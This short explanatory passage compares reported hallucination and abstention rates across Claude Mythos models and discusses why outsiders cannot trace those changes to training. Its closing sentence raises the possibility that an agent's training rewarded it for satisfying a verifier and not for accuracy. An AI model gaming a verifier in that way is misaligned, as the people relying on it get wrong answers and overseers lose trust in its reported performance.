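A newer model can make more errors from memory than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, was more cautious on a set of obscure questions in 12 languages. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of its system card, it got 12.1% wrong and said it was unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right.

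Such figures show that error rates changed but not which part of training changed them, because a company may have altered the training data, the reward, the search tool and the instructions between two models. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that even when developers release a research agent's model and training data, they usually leave out the reward function. Outsiders can then measure the agent's errors but cannot check whether training rewarded it for accuracy or for satisfying a particular verifier.
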